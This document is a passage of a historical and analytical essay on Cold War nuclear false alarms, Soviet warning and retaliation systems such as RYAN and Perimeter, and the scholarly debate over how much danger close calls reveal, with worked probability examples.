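Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, may have combined two alarms in the best-known story about this one. Robert Gates, a former official who later became defence secretary, wrote down the story as Brzezinski had told it to him. In Gates's account, a telephone call woke Brzezinski at three in the morning. His military assistant, William Odom, reported 250 missiles and then, in a second call, 2,200. A third call cancelled the alarm a minute before Brzezinski would have rung the president. But Odom also monitored the warning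 conference on the night of 3 June 1980, which he described as "eerie", and that alarm certainly began in the small hours.

NORAD officers told Hart that they had seen the danger of testing on live machines and had recommended a separate computer for tests, but that the request had failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, the government paid $16 million for a test centre away from the command post, with its own equivalent of the warning system. The centre opened in September 1980. GAO concluded that this type of false alert should not happen again, which is reasonable if engineers do all their testing there.

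On 14 November, after newspapers had reported the false alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply was insulting. He warned his colleagues that such false alerts were not rare and that officials had grown complacent about them. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence noticed the American alert while it was happening. If it did, Soviet officers would have seen American aircraft take off and had no way to know why.

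### A faulty chip, 3 and 6 June 1980

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending messages over them. Each test message used the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980, a chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so different posts received different numbers. The computers that analysed the sensor data were working normally, and NORAD's staff had no display showing the outgoing messages.

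At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later they showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller still sent all the alert bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start their engines. When the screens cleared, he had the crews shut down the engines but stay on board. SAC's screens then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's showed submarine-launched ones.

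Officers at every post decided within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and the attacks reported to each post differed significantly. The officers could check the sensors because the satellites and one of the radar systems sent their data directly to all four posts, as well as through NORAD. The false missiles appeared only on the circuit from NORAD.

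The other two clues were partly luck, since they came from the chip failing at random. If it had sent every post the same plausible numbers, the officers would have had only the sensors to show that the screen was wrong, as in November 1979.

The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but the conference itself led to military movements. Standard procedure for such a conference required the Pacific Command to ready its airborne command post, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that nothing was coming. It stayed in the air for several hours, according to the National Security Archive. The president's airborne command post taxied into position but did not take off, and this time NORAD launched no fighters.

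Engineers then ran the system in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. They succeeded at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD switched to a backup computer. The Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), a memo to Carter, confirms that NORAD stopped using 427M as its main source of warning for the other posts. Investigators blamed a single integrated circuit worth 46 cents. Several laboratories examined the circuit and ruled out tarnish. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had not been able to make the circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

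The changes went well beyond replacing the chip:

- NORAD gave its line tests a format that contained no missile numbers.
- New software checked that each outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it.
- A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were transmitting, and an alarm sounded if a real warning went out.
- SAC's duty officer, who had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first, under most conditions.

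The last change made a needless alert less likely, but it used up some of the few minutes bombers would have to escape a real attack. Senators Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the controllers, who had dealt well with bad data, could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

The two inquiries disagreed about procurement. Hart and Goldwater complained that the military had to buy warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers, which guaranteed outdated equipment. GAO looked for a link between those rules and the false alerts and found none. It blamed faulty procedures and a lack of software checks on outgoing messages. GAO has the stronger argument on these incidents, because newer computers would not have helped if engineers had still tested them live or sent attack messages filled with zeros.

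Repairs like these address a known fault. Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might one day cause another alert. GAO reported in its 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, that false events had not stopped.

### Sunlight on clouds, 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would show up against dark space. In September 1983, sunlight reflected off high clouds into a satellite's view, and the system wrongly identified the glare as rocket exhaust.

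Most of what is known about events in the control centre south of Moscow comes from Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, who gave many interviews from the 1990s until his death in 2017. By his account, the system reported one missile and then four more, and rated the reliability of the warning as "highest". He told his superiors within minutes that it was a false alarm. His reasons were that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, that the system was new and he did not fully trust it, and that the ground radars had picked up nothing. He admitted that he had not been certain.

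Some of his reasons were stronger than others. The small number of missiles was good evidence against an attack meant to disarm the Soviet Union, though not against every kind of attack. The lack of radar detections meant little at first, because the radars could not have detected missiles from America until much later in the flight. It became strong evidence only as the minutes passed and nothing appeared.

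General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-warning forces, also described the alarm publicly in the 1990s. His account agrees with Petrov's that the alarm was false and came on Petrov's watch, and that Petrov handled it correctly. It cannot confirm what Petrov was thinking, which is the part of the story people most often retell, and it does not show what the Soviet leadership would have done if Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack. Moscow never published an inquiry like the American ones, and no forces are known to have moved. Engineers reportedly changed the software afterwards, and the Soviet Union later added satellites that viewed the missile fields from another angle.

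Soviet fear of an attack at the time is better documented than the alarm itself. Records released by the National Security Archive (2018) include a speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made detecting preparations for a nuclear strike the agency's main objective from 1981. By 1983 he led the country, and senior figures in the Politburo, the armed forces and intelligence feared, to varying degrees, that the West would strike first under cover of a NATO exercise that autumn. These records do not concern Oko, but they suggest that Petrov's superiors might have found a report of an attack easier to believe than American commanders would have in 1979.

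### What one alarm is worth

How much an alarm should change someone's mind depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the chance of an attack today is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 95 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 days without an attack, or about once every three years.

Now imagine ten million such days. There will be attacks on 100 of them, and the sensor will detect 95. On the remaining days it will give about 10,000 false alarms. So out of roughly 10,095 alarms, 95 are real, and the chance that any one alarm means an attack is about 0.9 percent. Written as a formula, this is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

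P(attack | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.00001) / (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.009

The expression on the left means "the probability of an attack, given an alarm". Many people expect it to be closer to 95 percent, which is actually the probability of an alarm given an attack. The two are very different when attacks are rare. If Thule's screens did show a certainty of 99.9 percent in 1960, the figure may have described how closely the echoes resembled missiles. It could not have been the probability of war unless someone had also entered an estimate of how likely war was that morning.

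A second sensor with the same error rates, working independently of the first, would also detect about 90 of the 95 real attacks. It would repeat only 1 in 1,000 of the false alarms, which leaves 10. When both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real is therefore about 90 percent. Dual phenomenology, the cross-check between satellites and radar, is based on this arithmetic, because a single alarm on a quiet day is very weak evidence of an attack.

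The invented false alarm rate makes the sensor look more reliable than the real warning system was. Officers held four threat assessment conferences in the 547 days that Hart and Goldwater covered, or about one every 137 days, and none involved a real attack. If each conference counts as one alarm and the other numbers stay the same, the chance that an alarm is real falls to about 1 in 770.

### When two sensors are really one

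The second alarm is so valuable because the example assumes that the sensors fail independently. Suppose instead that the same software processes the data from both, and that 1 percent of the false alarms start in that software and appear on both displays. Then 100 of the 10,000 false alarms will appear to be confirmed, in addition to about 10 that appear on both displays by coincidence. Since there are 90 real attacks, the chance that an alarm on both displays is real falls from 90 percent to about 45 percent.

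| Share of false alarms that begin in shared software | Chance of attack after two alarms, quiet day | Chance of attack after two alarms, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 45% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 8% | 99% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 95% |
| All (the second display only repeats the first) | 0.9% | 91% |

Independent false alarms almost never coincide, so even a rare fault shared by both displays can account for most of the times both are wrong at once.

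In November 1979, officers at three command posts saw the same false attack. This might have looked like three confirmations, but it all came from one set of test data. Test data that enters the system after the sensors can look like readings from both satellites and radars. To check the alarm, the officers needed readings that had not passed through the faulty part of the system. During the false alarm of June 1980, direct lines from the satellites and radar provided such readings.

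A direct line does not help if the sensor itself gives a false reading, as happened with the moon in 1960 and sunlight in 1983. Operators then need a different kind of sensor, or need to know what an attack should look like. A computer that combines all the readings may give a better assessment most of the time. But if its operators can no longer see the separate readings, they cannot make the comparison that exposed the false attack in June 1980.

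### The same alarm in a crisis

The last column of the table assumes that a confrontation has raised the chance of an attack today from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Over 10,000 such days, the sensor would detect 95 of the 100 attacks and give about 10 false alarms. A single alarm would now mean a 91 percent chance of an attack. Almost all of the change comes from what the leader believed before the alarm, since the sensor is no better than it was on the quiet day.

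This is worrying because the starting figure is a judgement, and frightened people may judge it badly. If the true starting chance were still 1 in 100,000, a leader who assumed 1 in 100 would treat an alarm as nearly certain when it had only a 0.9 percent chance of being real. A second display would not correct the mistake. In the crisis column, the chance of an attack stays above 90 percent even when the second display is worthless, so a leader who looked only at the final figure could easily miss that the check had added nothing. The example also holds the false alarm rate steady, although in a real crisis the rate might rise as forces move and operators look harder for signs of attack.

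Most of the documented false alarms happened outside an acute confrontation. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were poor in 1979 and 1980, and Soviet leaders were afraid in 1983, but the two countries were not openly on the brink of war when any of these alarms occurred. False warnings also occurred during the Cuban missile crisis, some of them involving NORAD, but according to the National Security Archive they remained virtually unknown for many years. The famous cases therefore show how officers caught errors when they had good reason to expect that an alarm was false.

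They would also have had less room for a mistake in 1962. Within a day of raising its alert level during the Cuban crisis, SAC had 1,436 bombers and 145 missiles ready for war, and it kept about 65 B-52s in the air at a time. Wainstein and colleagues report that in the early 1960s SAC could launch at most 14 percent of its alert aircraft within eight minutes at its normal state of readiness, and up to 43 percent at the level it reached during the crisis. SAC could recall bombers after take-off, but not missiles.

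## Has a computer ever advised leaders or stood ready to act in a nuclear crisis?

In the false alarms of 1960 to 1983, computers reported what sensors seemed to have detected, and people judged what the reports meant and how to respond. Two Soviet systems from the later Cold War came closer to the roles people now worry about giving AI, though neither used machine learning. The first was a computer model attached to RYAN, a KGB programme for spotting preparations for a nuclear attack. It scored Soviet strength against American strength, and the KGB sent the results to the country's leaders. The second, Perimeter, was designed to transmit a launch order if those leaders were dead.

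### A score for the danger of attack

Almost everything publicly known about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The National Security Archive tried for twelve years to obtain the review and received it in 2015 with many passages still blacked out.

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and started using it in 1979. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without such a model. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it gained decisive overall superiority, so a measure of relative strength also served as a warning of war.

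About 200 KGB employees entered the data. The model had 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. State planners supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The program then expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power.

| Soviet score | Reported meaning |
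|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score the model had reached by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, KGB and military chiefs would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to a partly blacked-out passage, the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of that point, but the deletions hide who made the claim. The board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans, or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on it.

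Someone had to decide how to weight the model's 40,000 elements against one another, such as a currency reserve against a submarine. The thresholds were even harder to justify. No nuclear power had ever launched a nuclear attack on another, so the KGB had no cases to show whether the danger began at a score of 40 or at some other number. It relied instead on the Second World War, which was fought almost entirely without nuclear weapons.

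The Politburo reportedly received the model's results once a month. The board says it is unclear how much they influenced the Politburo's thinking, but suspects that a computer model appealed to leaders who had almost all trained as engineers. Engineers also know, however, how easily a model can be wrong. The board also cites American simulations in which Soviet forces, after a surprise attack, could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed. These show that Soviet planners had reason to worry, but they are weak evidence of what the KGB's program reported, because counting surviving warheads is a much narrower task than scoring a whole country's power.

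### How a demand for signs produces signs

RYAN also relied on KGB officers abroad. In February 1983, KGB headquarters gave its stations in NATO countries a standing order to look for preparations for a nuclear attack. Moscow estimated that a strike would come seven to ten days after NATO's preliminary decision, so it wanted signs of that decision. It asked for information on the president's airborne headquarters, the flow of gold on Wall Street and the movement of expensive jewellery and paintings. Later it told the London station to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses.

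The board reports that in March 1984 the London station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. By then most of the London officers doubted the whole effort, but they forwarded what they could find. KGB field reports usually left out their specific sources, so an analyst in Moscow could not easily tell a secret agent's report from a newspaper cutting.

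The result could mislead even if none of these officers lied. The Soviet bloc's intelligence services eventually settled on a list of 292 signs. Suppose each sign has a 5 percent chance (an invented figure) of appearing in an ordinary fortnight. On average, about fifteen would then appear every fortnight even if nobody were planning a war, and an analyst who didn't know this was normal would find them alarming.

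Adding up weak signs makes the problem worse. If a blood drive is twice as likely before a war as at other times, news of one raises a 1 in 100,000 chance of attack to about 1 in 50,000. Ten such signs would raise it to about 1 in 100 if they were independent. But the reports are not independent if ten stations send them because they all received the same order to look, or because they all read the same newspapers. Treating them as independent is the same mistake as counting two warning displays that run on shared software as two confirmations.

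Moscow's 1983 order provided part of a remedy by requiring KGB stations to report every two weeks, even when they had nothing new. It was the first time the KGB had demanded negative reports from its stations. These reports could have shown how often nothing happened, but the London station often missed the deadline, and headquarters rewarded the reports that fitted its fears.

Much of this evidence probably comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He was well placed to know what his own station sent, but much less well placed to know how Soviet leaders interpreted it. The newspaper and blood-donor reports came after the best-known episode in the RYAN story.

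### The dispute over Able Archer 83

That episode was Able Archer 83, an exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983 in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The exercise was annual, but the 1983 one used new procedures and simulated moving NATO forces from normal readiness through each stage of alert. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe.

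The board reports an unusual Soviet response. Air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to their units. One order suspended all flights except intelligence flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but found it hard to gauge how worried they were. It had read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, and it recommended that the government interview Soviet officials too.

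In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles rejects the idea that the exercise nearly caused a war. He uses East German and Czechoslovak intelligence files, some Soviet party records and interviews with former Soviet officials. The KGB's archives remain closed, so he relies heavily on its allies' records.

In those files, RYAN in 1983 looks like a research project. The KGB ran it from a research institute, not an operational department. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions" about it had yet to be made. The services did not settle the list of 292 signs until 1986. Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time". Miles concludes that nobody would have trusted such a system with a decision to strike first.

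This is hard to reconcile with a model that had been in use since 1979 and produced monthly reports for the Politburo. Perhaps the same name referred to two computer projects, an older one that scored the long-term balance of power and a newer one meant to sort signs of an imminent attack. Miles's documents are about the newer one, and he does not discuss the 100-point scale. A document in the National Security Archive's collection mentions a Soviet method that "cataloged and computerized" the balance of forces. The Archive thinks this may have been a computer that Gordievsky said was in the Ministry of Defence, not the KGB. If there were two projects, Miles could be right that the warning system was unfinished, and the board could also be right that leaders received a score.

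On the exercise itself, Miles has several kinds of evidence that Soviet-bloc governments stayed calm:

- An East German military briefing said in advance that the nuclear part of the exercise followed from its training aims and did not reflect NATO's view of the world situation.
- Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that NATO was preparing for war.
- The Czechoslovak military intelligence report gave Able Archer little more than a page.
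- The Politburo discussed only domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise, although it had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down.
- Former senior officers and officials, including the chief adviser on nuclear doctrine to the Soviet General Staff, later denied that anyone had expected an attack.

The allied reports are the strongest of these because they date from the time and their writers had no reason to play down a danger to their own countries. But they show what East Berlin and Prague thought, and Moscow didn't share everything with its allies. The interviews come closer to the Soviet leadership, but the officials gave them years later and may have wanted to appear calmer than they had been.

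The two accounts also differ on when the alert ended. Miles says it ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to simulated nuclear strikes, and reasons that frightened leaders would not have relaxed then. But his article also treats the whole of 7 to 11 November as the period involving nuclear use, which weakens his point about the timing. The board says only that the alert had apparently ended by 11 November. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter to the journal *Survival*, had earlier used a US Air Force report to correct another historian's dates for the exercise.

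The most important document that historians have not found is a telegram from Moscow. Gordievsky said that on 8 or 9 November headquarters told its stations of an alert at American bases, which might mean that the countdown to a nuclear first strike had begun. Miles thinks Gordievsky most likely misread a report of unfounded rumours. The board's account also mentions a telegram on one of those dates, but describes it as a request for information about American bases and signs of an attack. Such a request is weaker evidence of panic than a report that preparations for an attack had started.

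A CIA study (1997) judged that the wider war scare reflected genuine Soviet fears more than propaganda. That can be true even if Able Archer alarmed nobody in the Kremlin, since leaders can fear an attack in the coming years without expecting one immediately. The board also criticised American analysts on grounds that hold even if Miles is right. It wanted them to estimate both how likely each explanation of Soviet behaviour was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 they had instead declared firmly that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict.

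Neither side shows that the computer advised anyone in November 1983. The board says reliance on the model was probably a major factor in Soviet fears of a surprise attack in general. But it explains the alarm over Able Archer by pointing to bad relations, Andropov's illness, and the Warsaw Pact's habit of imagining that a NATO attack would begin from an exercise. The board gives no score for that month. Miles has the better case on the exercise, but without the KGB and General Staff files he can't rule out that a few people at the top were frightened.

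### Perimeter and the order that might never come

However alarming the score, people still made the decision. Perimeter was designed in case those people were killed. According to the board, probably no more than three Soviet politicians could authorise a nuclear launch, and after confirming an attack they might have had ten minutes at most to confer, agree and issue orders. If they failed, the missiles would probably have stayed in their silos. The rest of the Soviet arsenal was a weak backup, because no bombers stood on runway alert and only 15 to 18 percent of the missile submarines were on patrol or on their way to it. The Soviets also believed, wrongly, that the new American Pershing II missiles could reach Moscow from West Germany, and estimated that they would cut its warning to about eight minutes.

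Most accounts of Perimeter, as Horowitz summarises them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describe the following sequence:

1. The system detects a nuclear attack.
2. It notifies the Soviet General Staff and looks for a response.
3. If none comes, it transfers launch authority to local commanders.
4. It fires communication rockets, which notify watch commanders of the order to launch.

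People disagree about how automatic Perimeter was, and much depends on its last two steps. If the local commanders could still refuse, it delegated the decision to them. If they only had to carry out an order the rockets sent, the machine had in effect made the decision. In some later accounts, leaders had to switch the system on in advance and a small crew in a bunker made the final decision. According to Horowitz, the United States automated less. Its system for sending launch orders also delivered them automatically to distant commanders, but a human had to activate it first.

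Analysts also disagree about whether Perimeter was ever fully deployed. The board wrote in 1990 that there was no evidence that launch authority had passed to the General Staff or to the commanders of the nuclear forces. Perimeter may not have been in full service, or the board may not have counted a transfer of authority that would happen only after an attack. The board may also not have known about the system, even though it had access to some of the most secret American intelligence. If so, outsiders should be slow to assume that they would know about a similar system today.

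Perimeter's nickname, "Dead Hand", suggests a machine that makes nuclear war more likely. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it and later described it publicly, argued that it gave leaders a reason to wait. A leader who receives an uncertain warning can make two mistakes: launching when the alarm is false, or waiting when it is real and losing the chance to retaliate. Perimeter makes the second mistake less costly. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is real and *r* the chance that retaliation will happen even if the leader dies. If the leader thinks the two mistakes equally bad, launching at once looks better only when

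p × (1 − r) > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1 / (2 − r)

With no backup, *r* is zero and the leader would launch once the warning seemed more than 50 percent likely to be real. With a backup that works nine times out of ten, the threshold rises to about 91 percent. A leader who thought it far worse to start a nuclear war by mistake would demand more certainty in both cases, but the backup would still raise the threshold.

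The argument is sound only if the leader trusts the backup. It also leaves out the new danger that Perimeter itself might make a mistake, for instance if communications failed in a crisis while its sensors wrongly indicated nuclear explosions. Calming leaders is a reasonable theory of Perimeter's purpose, but no public record shows a Soviet leader deciding to wait because it existed.

### What each system is a precedent for

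The scoring model is a precedent for building decision support. If the board's sources were right, a nuclear-armed government used a computer to assess the danger of war and arranged for its leaders to see the result regularly. No known decision depended on that result, so the model is evidence only of the influence the KGB intended it to have. Researchers can at least read a language model's advice to players in a simulated crisis, but they have only one dated score and a few thresholds from the Soviet model.

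RYAN's reporting network is the more useful precedent, even though it involved little computing. It shows how people can keep giving a system evidence for its underlying assumption while doubting that assumption themselves. Machine learning would not remove that risk, because a program that learns to recognise preparations for war still depends on which reports people send it and what they leave out.

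Perimeter is a precedent for planning to delegate action, since Soviet designers prepared for a machine to pass on the authority to launch. But nobody has documented its use in a crisis, so there is no operating record from which to judge its safety. Perimeter also supports Horowitz's expectation that states which doubt their ability to retaliate will be more tempted by automation, although one case is weak evidence, especially if he had it in mind when he formed the theory.

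## How much danger does a close call prove?

Close calls are incidents that might have led to nuclear use but did not. In the false alarms of 1960 to 1983, for example, officers rejected the reports in time and nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Some analysts conclude from such incidents that the world has repeatedly come close to nuclear war, and others that the safeguards work. People who want to judge a new technology turn to close calls because no nuclear war has ever begun by mistake, and these incidents are the nearest thing to a record of how one might.

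A close call shows only that one safeguard failed and another held. Saying that disaster "nearly happened" adds a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some fact had been different. When a duty officer disbelieves a false warning on his screen, the incident ends before anyone tests the later safeguards. It therefore can't show whether his commander, and then the president, would have believed the warning if he had.

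One success is weak evidence even about the safeguard that held. Suppose an analyst thinks the safeguard is equally likely to be strong, holding 99 percent of the time, or weak, holding 50 percent of the time. After seeing it hold once, the analyst should put the odds that it is strong at about two to one. Ten successes in similar incidents would raise the odds above 900 to one, but nuclear incidents are rarely similar enough to count as repeated trials.

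A longer list of close calls doesn't necessarily mean more danger either. The chance of disaster depends on how often something starts to go wrong and how likely all the remaining safeguards are to fail when it does. If newly opened files raise the number of known incidents from five to twenty, things went wrong four times as often as previously thought, but the remaining safeguards also held twenty times instead of five. Historians therefore need to know how much still stood between each incident and a nuclear explosion, which they can only work out one case at a time.

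### The bear at Duluth

Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the security fence for a human intruder. American planners expected saboteurs to strike before any Soviet nuclear attack. The guard shot at the bear and raised the sabotage alarm, which automatically set off linked alarms at nearby bases. The one at Volk Field, Wisconsin, was faulty, so the crews there heard the klaxon that ordered nuclear-armed F-106 fighters into the air. Commanders had told the pilots that there would be no practice drills, so the pilots believed a nuclear war was starting. The base commander contacted Duluth and learned of the error, and an officer drove his car onto the runway, flashing its lights, to stop the aircraft.

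The political scientist Scott Sagan tells the story in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his history of accidents and false warnings in the American nuclear forces. He concludes that a fighter might have shot down an American bomber, a narrower danger than an accidental world war. SAC was moving bombers to other bases, possibly including Volk Field, and flying others on secret routes, and nobody had fully informed the fighter crews about either.

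For that to involve a nuclear explosion, several more things had to go wrong after the klaxon sounded:

1. The fighters take off before anyone stops them.
2. Ground controllers fail to call them back by radio.
3. A pilot meets an American bomber that he does not know about.
4. He takes it for a Soviet one, despite its appearance and any identification signals.
5. He fires a nuclear weapon at it, with or without authority.

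For the explosion to start a nuclear war, leaders in Washington or Moscow would also have had to mistake it for an enemy attack and order a nuclear strike in response.

If each of the five steps had a 1 in 10 chance of following from the one before, the alarm had a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a nuclear explosion. If each step had an even chance, the overall chance was 1 in 32. Both estimates rest on invented odds, and no surviving record would let a historian choose between them.

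A reader inclined to trust the safeguards would point to the second step. Duluth was a direction centre, which guided fighters to their targets, so people who knew the cause of the alarm could probably have reached the pilots. The fighters would have found no Soviet bombers. The check that worked was also ordinary. The base commander asked what was happening before he let armed aircraft leave. Air Defense Command later changed the klaxon system to prevent a repeat.

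Sagan begins with how the steps were connected. A pilot who believed that war had started would still believe it at the third, fourth and fifth steps, which would make each mistake more likely. The ban on drills, meant to prevent confusion, had removed his best reason to doubt the klaxon. SAC had dispersed its bombers to protect them from a surprise attack, but this put them in the way of American fighters. Each precaution made sense to the people who ordered it, but the combination was dangerous.

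The need for presidential authority was also a weaker barrier than it sounds. From 1957 to 1968, senior American commanders had advance permission to use nuclear weapons if there was no time for the president to decide or no way to reach him. Two days after the Duluth alarm, fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off in Alaska to escort a lost American spy plane home. Individual pilots could arm and fire those missiles.

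The Duluth incident is therefore good evidence that a local fault could send nuclear-armed fighters towards a runway by mistake. It is much weaker evidence that a nuclear weapon nearly exploded over Wisconsin, and weaker still that the incident nearly started a war.

### The argument from luck

Sagan compared two theories of how organisations manage dangerous technology. According to the first, organisations can make it very safe with backup systems, training and learning from mistakes. The second comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and where one failure quickly leads to the next. Sagan found that the American nuclear record fitted Perrow's theory better. Backups make a system more complicated, and people who expect blame have little reason to report their errors.

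He also found that some official safeguards were not in effect. On 27 October 1962, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged a Minuteman missile's launch system so that they could bypass the standard procedure and launch it independently. An official in Washington counting safeguards that day would still have included that procedure.

In *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the British research institute Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) describe thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002. They conclude that the world has been lucky, and that individuals often prevented nuclear use by disobeying protocol. They acknowledge that their list may be complete or only the known part of a much larger set, and that each case can be interpreted in other ways. They also warn that the best-documented countries may look more dangerous because they have released more information.

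They chose the cases to study misjudgement and misperception. They left out the Berlin crisis of 1961, for example, because they thought deliberate hedging had driven the escalation there. Their list can show how misjudgement happens, but not what share of nuclear crises it accounts for.

The report's claim about disobedience fits some incidents better than others. In November 1979 and June 1980, American officers were doing their job when they checked the warnings against sensor data and rejected them. Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 looks more like personal judgement, though most of the evidence for his reasoning comes from him. Historians have also re-examined Able Archer, which the report lists as a Soviet misreading of a NATO exercise.

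Lewis and colleagues define risk as probability multiplied by consequences, and argue that the probability of inadvertent use is higher than people had widely believed, but they don't put a number on it. In 1955, a US Army office suggested that the acceptable chance per year of a bomb accidentally exploding in the United States was 1 in 100,000 for a hydrogen bomb and 1 in 125 for an atomic bomb. Thirteen incidents chosen to study misjudgement, not weapons accidents, cannot show whether the real risk of an accidental explosion was above or below either figure.

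The best evidence that luck helped prevent nuclear war comes from the Soviet submarine B-59, which American destroyers trapped near Cuba on 27 October 1962. The Americans dropped practice depth charges to make it surface, and its officers took them for real ones. B-59 had been out of contact with Moscow for days and its batteries were low. Its captain, fearing that war had begun, wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at the American ships, and the political officer agreed. Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, refused and persuaded the captain to surface. Arkhipov served the whole flotilla and could have sailed in another of its submarines, so nobody had planned his presence as a safeguard. This account depends heavily on what crew members said decades later, and they disagreed about how close the captain came to firing.

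Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House report, argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is dangerous, and he finds it acute in France. If officials credit good management for an outcome that depended on who happened to be aboard a submarine, they have no reason to fix what failed. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he adds that a "survivability bias" has shaped research on nuclear weapons. This bias matters for any estimate based on a history without a nuclear war.

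### The argument from working barriers

In *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), the French strategist Bruno Tertrais rejects the idea that the familiar close calls brought the world near to nuclear war. In a later letter to the journal *Inference*, he writes that the technical, procedural and human barriers to accidental or unauthorised use have worked properly. Several leaders have considered using nuclear weapons since 1945, but he thinks none came close to doing so.

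His position is stronger than it may first appear. Engineers add several layers of protection because they expect individual layers to fail. When a fire door stops a fire, people don't normally say that the whole building nearly burned down. An officer who questions a warning is one of those layers, so the system has worked when he catches the computer's error.

Much of the disagreement therefore concerns whether to count a person like Petrov as luck or as part of the system. One way to decide is to ask what other officers in his position would have done, though neither side has evidence of this. If nearly all of them would have called the alarm false, training and common sense protected the Soviet Union and his presence that night made little difference, but if half would have reported an attack, it was lucky that he was on duty.

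Tertrais is less convincing when he explains why no accident has led to nuclear use. He endorses the view that the tens of thousands of people who have handled nuclear weapons must have taken exceptional care, but he infers this largely from the absence of a disaster, which good luck would explain equally well. He also compares nuclear deterrence to driving to work, where people accept a small chance of death for a daily benefit. But nobody can look up the chance of nuclear war the way drivers can look up road death rates.

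Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, takes a similar view to Tertrais and suggests that the Cuban missile crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war. Tertrais also treats Cuba as the one possible exception, and mentions the submarine B-59 in particular, although he asks why a single torpedo would inevitably have led to the destruction of all life. That is a reasonable question, but it is about what would have followed the use of a nuclear weapon, not whether someone nearly used one. So the two sides agree more about B-59 than about any other incident.

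Neither camp is neutral. In a reply to Tertrais in the same journal, the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy acknowledges that he campaigns to abolish France's nuclear force and says that Tertrais campaigns to keep it. The Swiss and Austrian governments supported the Chatham House study, which urges vigilance until nuclear weapons are eliminated. These commitments don't make either argument wrong, but they are a reason to examine the psychology of close calls.

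### Why experts disagree about "nearly"

In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how professional observers of world politics handle claims that something almost happened. The claims differed mainly in whether they threatened or protected the observer's existing beliefs.

In the first study, the experts judged claims that a small change would have sent history in a very different direction. They tended to reject claims that undermined the theory they used to explain the past. In the second, Tetlock looked at experts whose forecasts had not come true. They tended to embrace claims that the predicted event had nearly happened, which let them say they had been almost right. Both tendencies were stronger in people who scored high on a measure of the need for simple explanations and firm conclusions.

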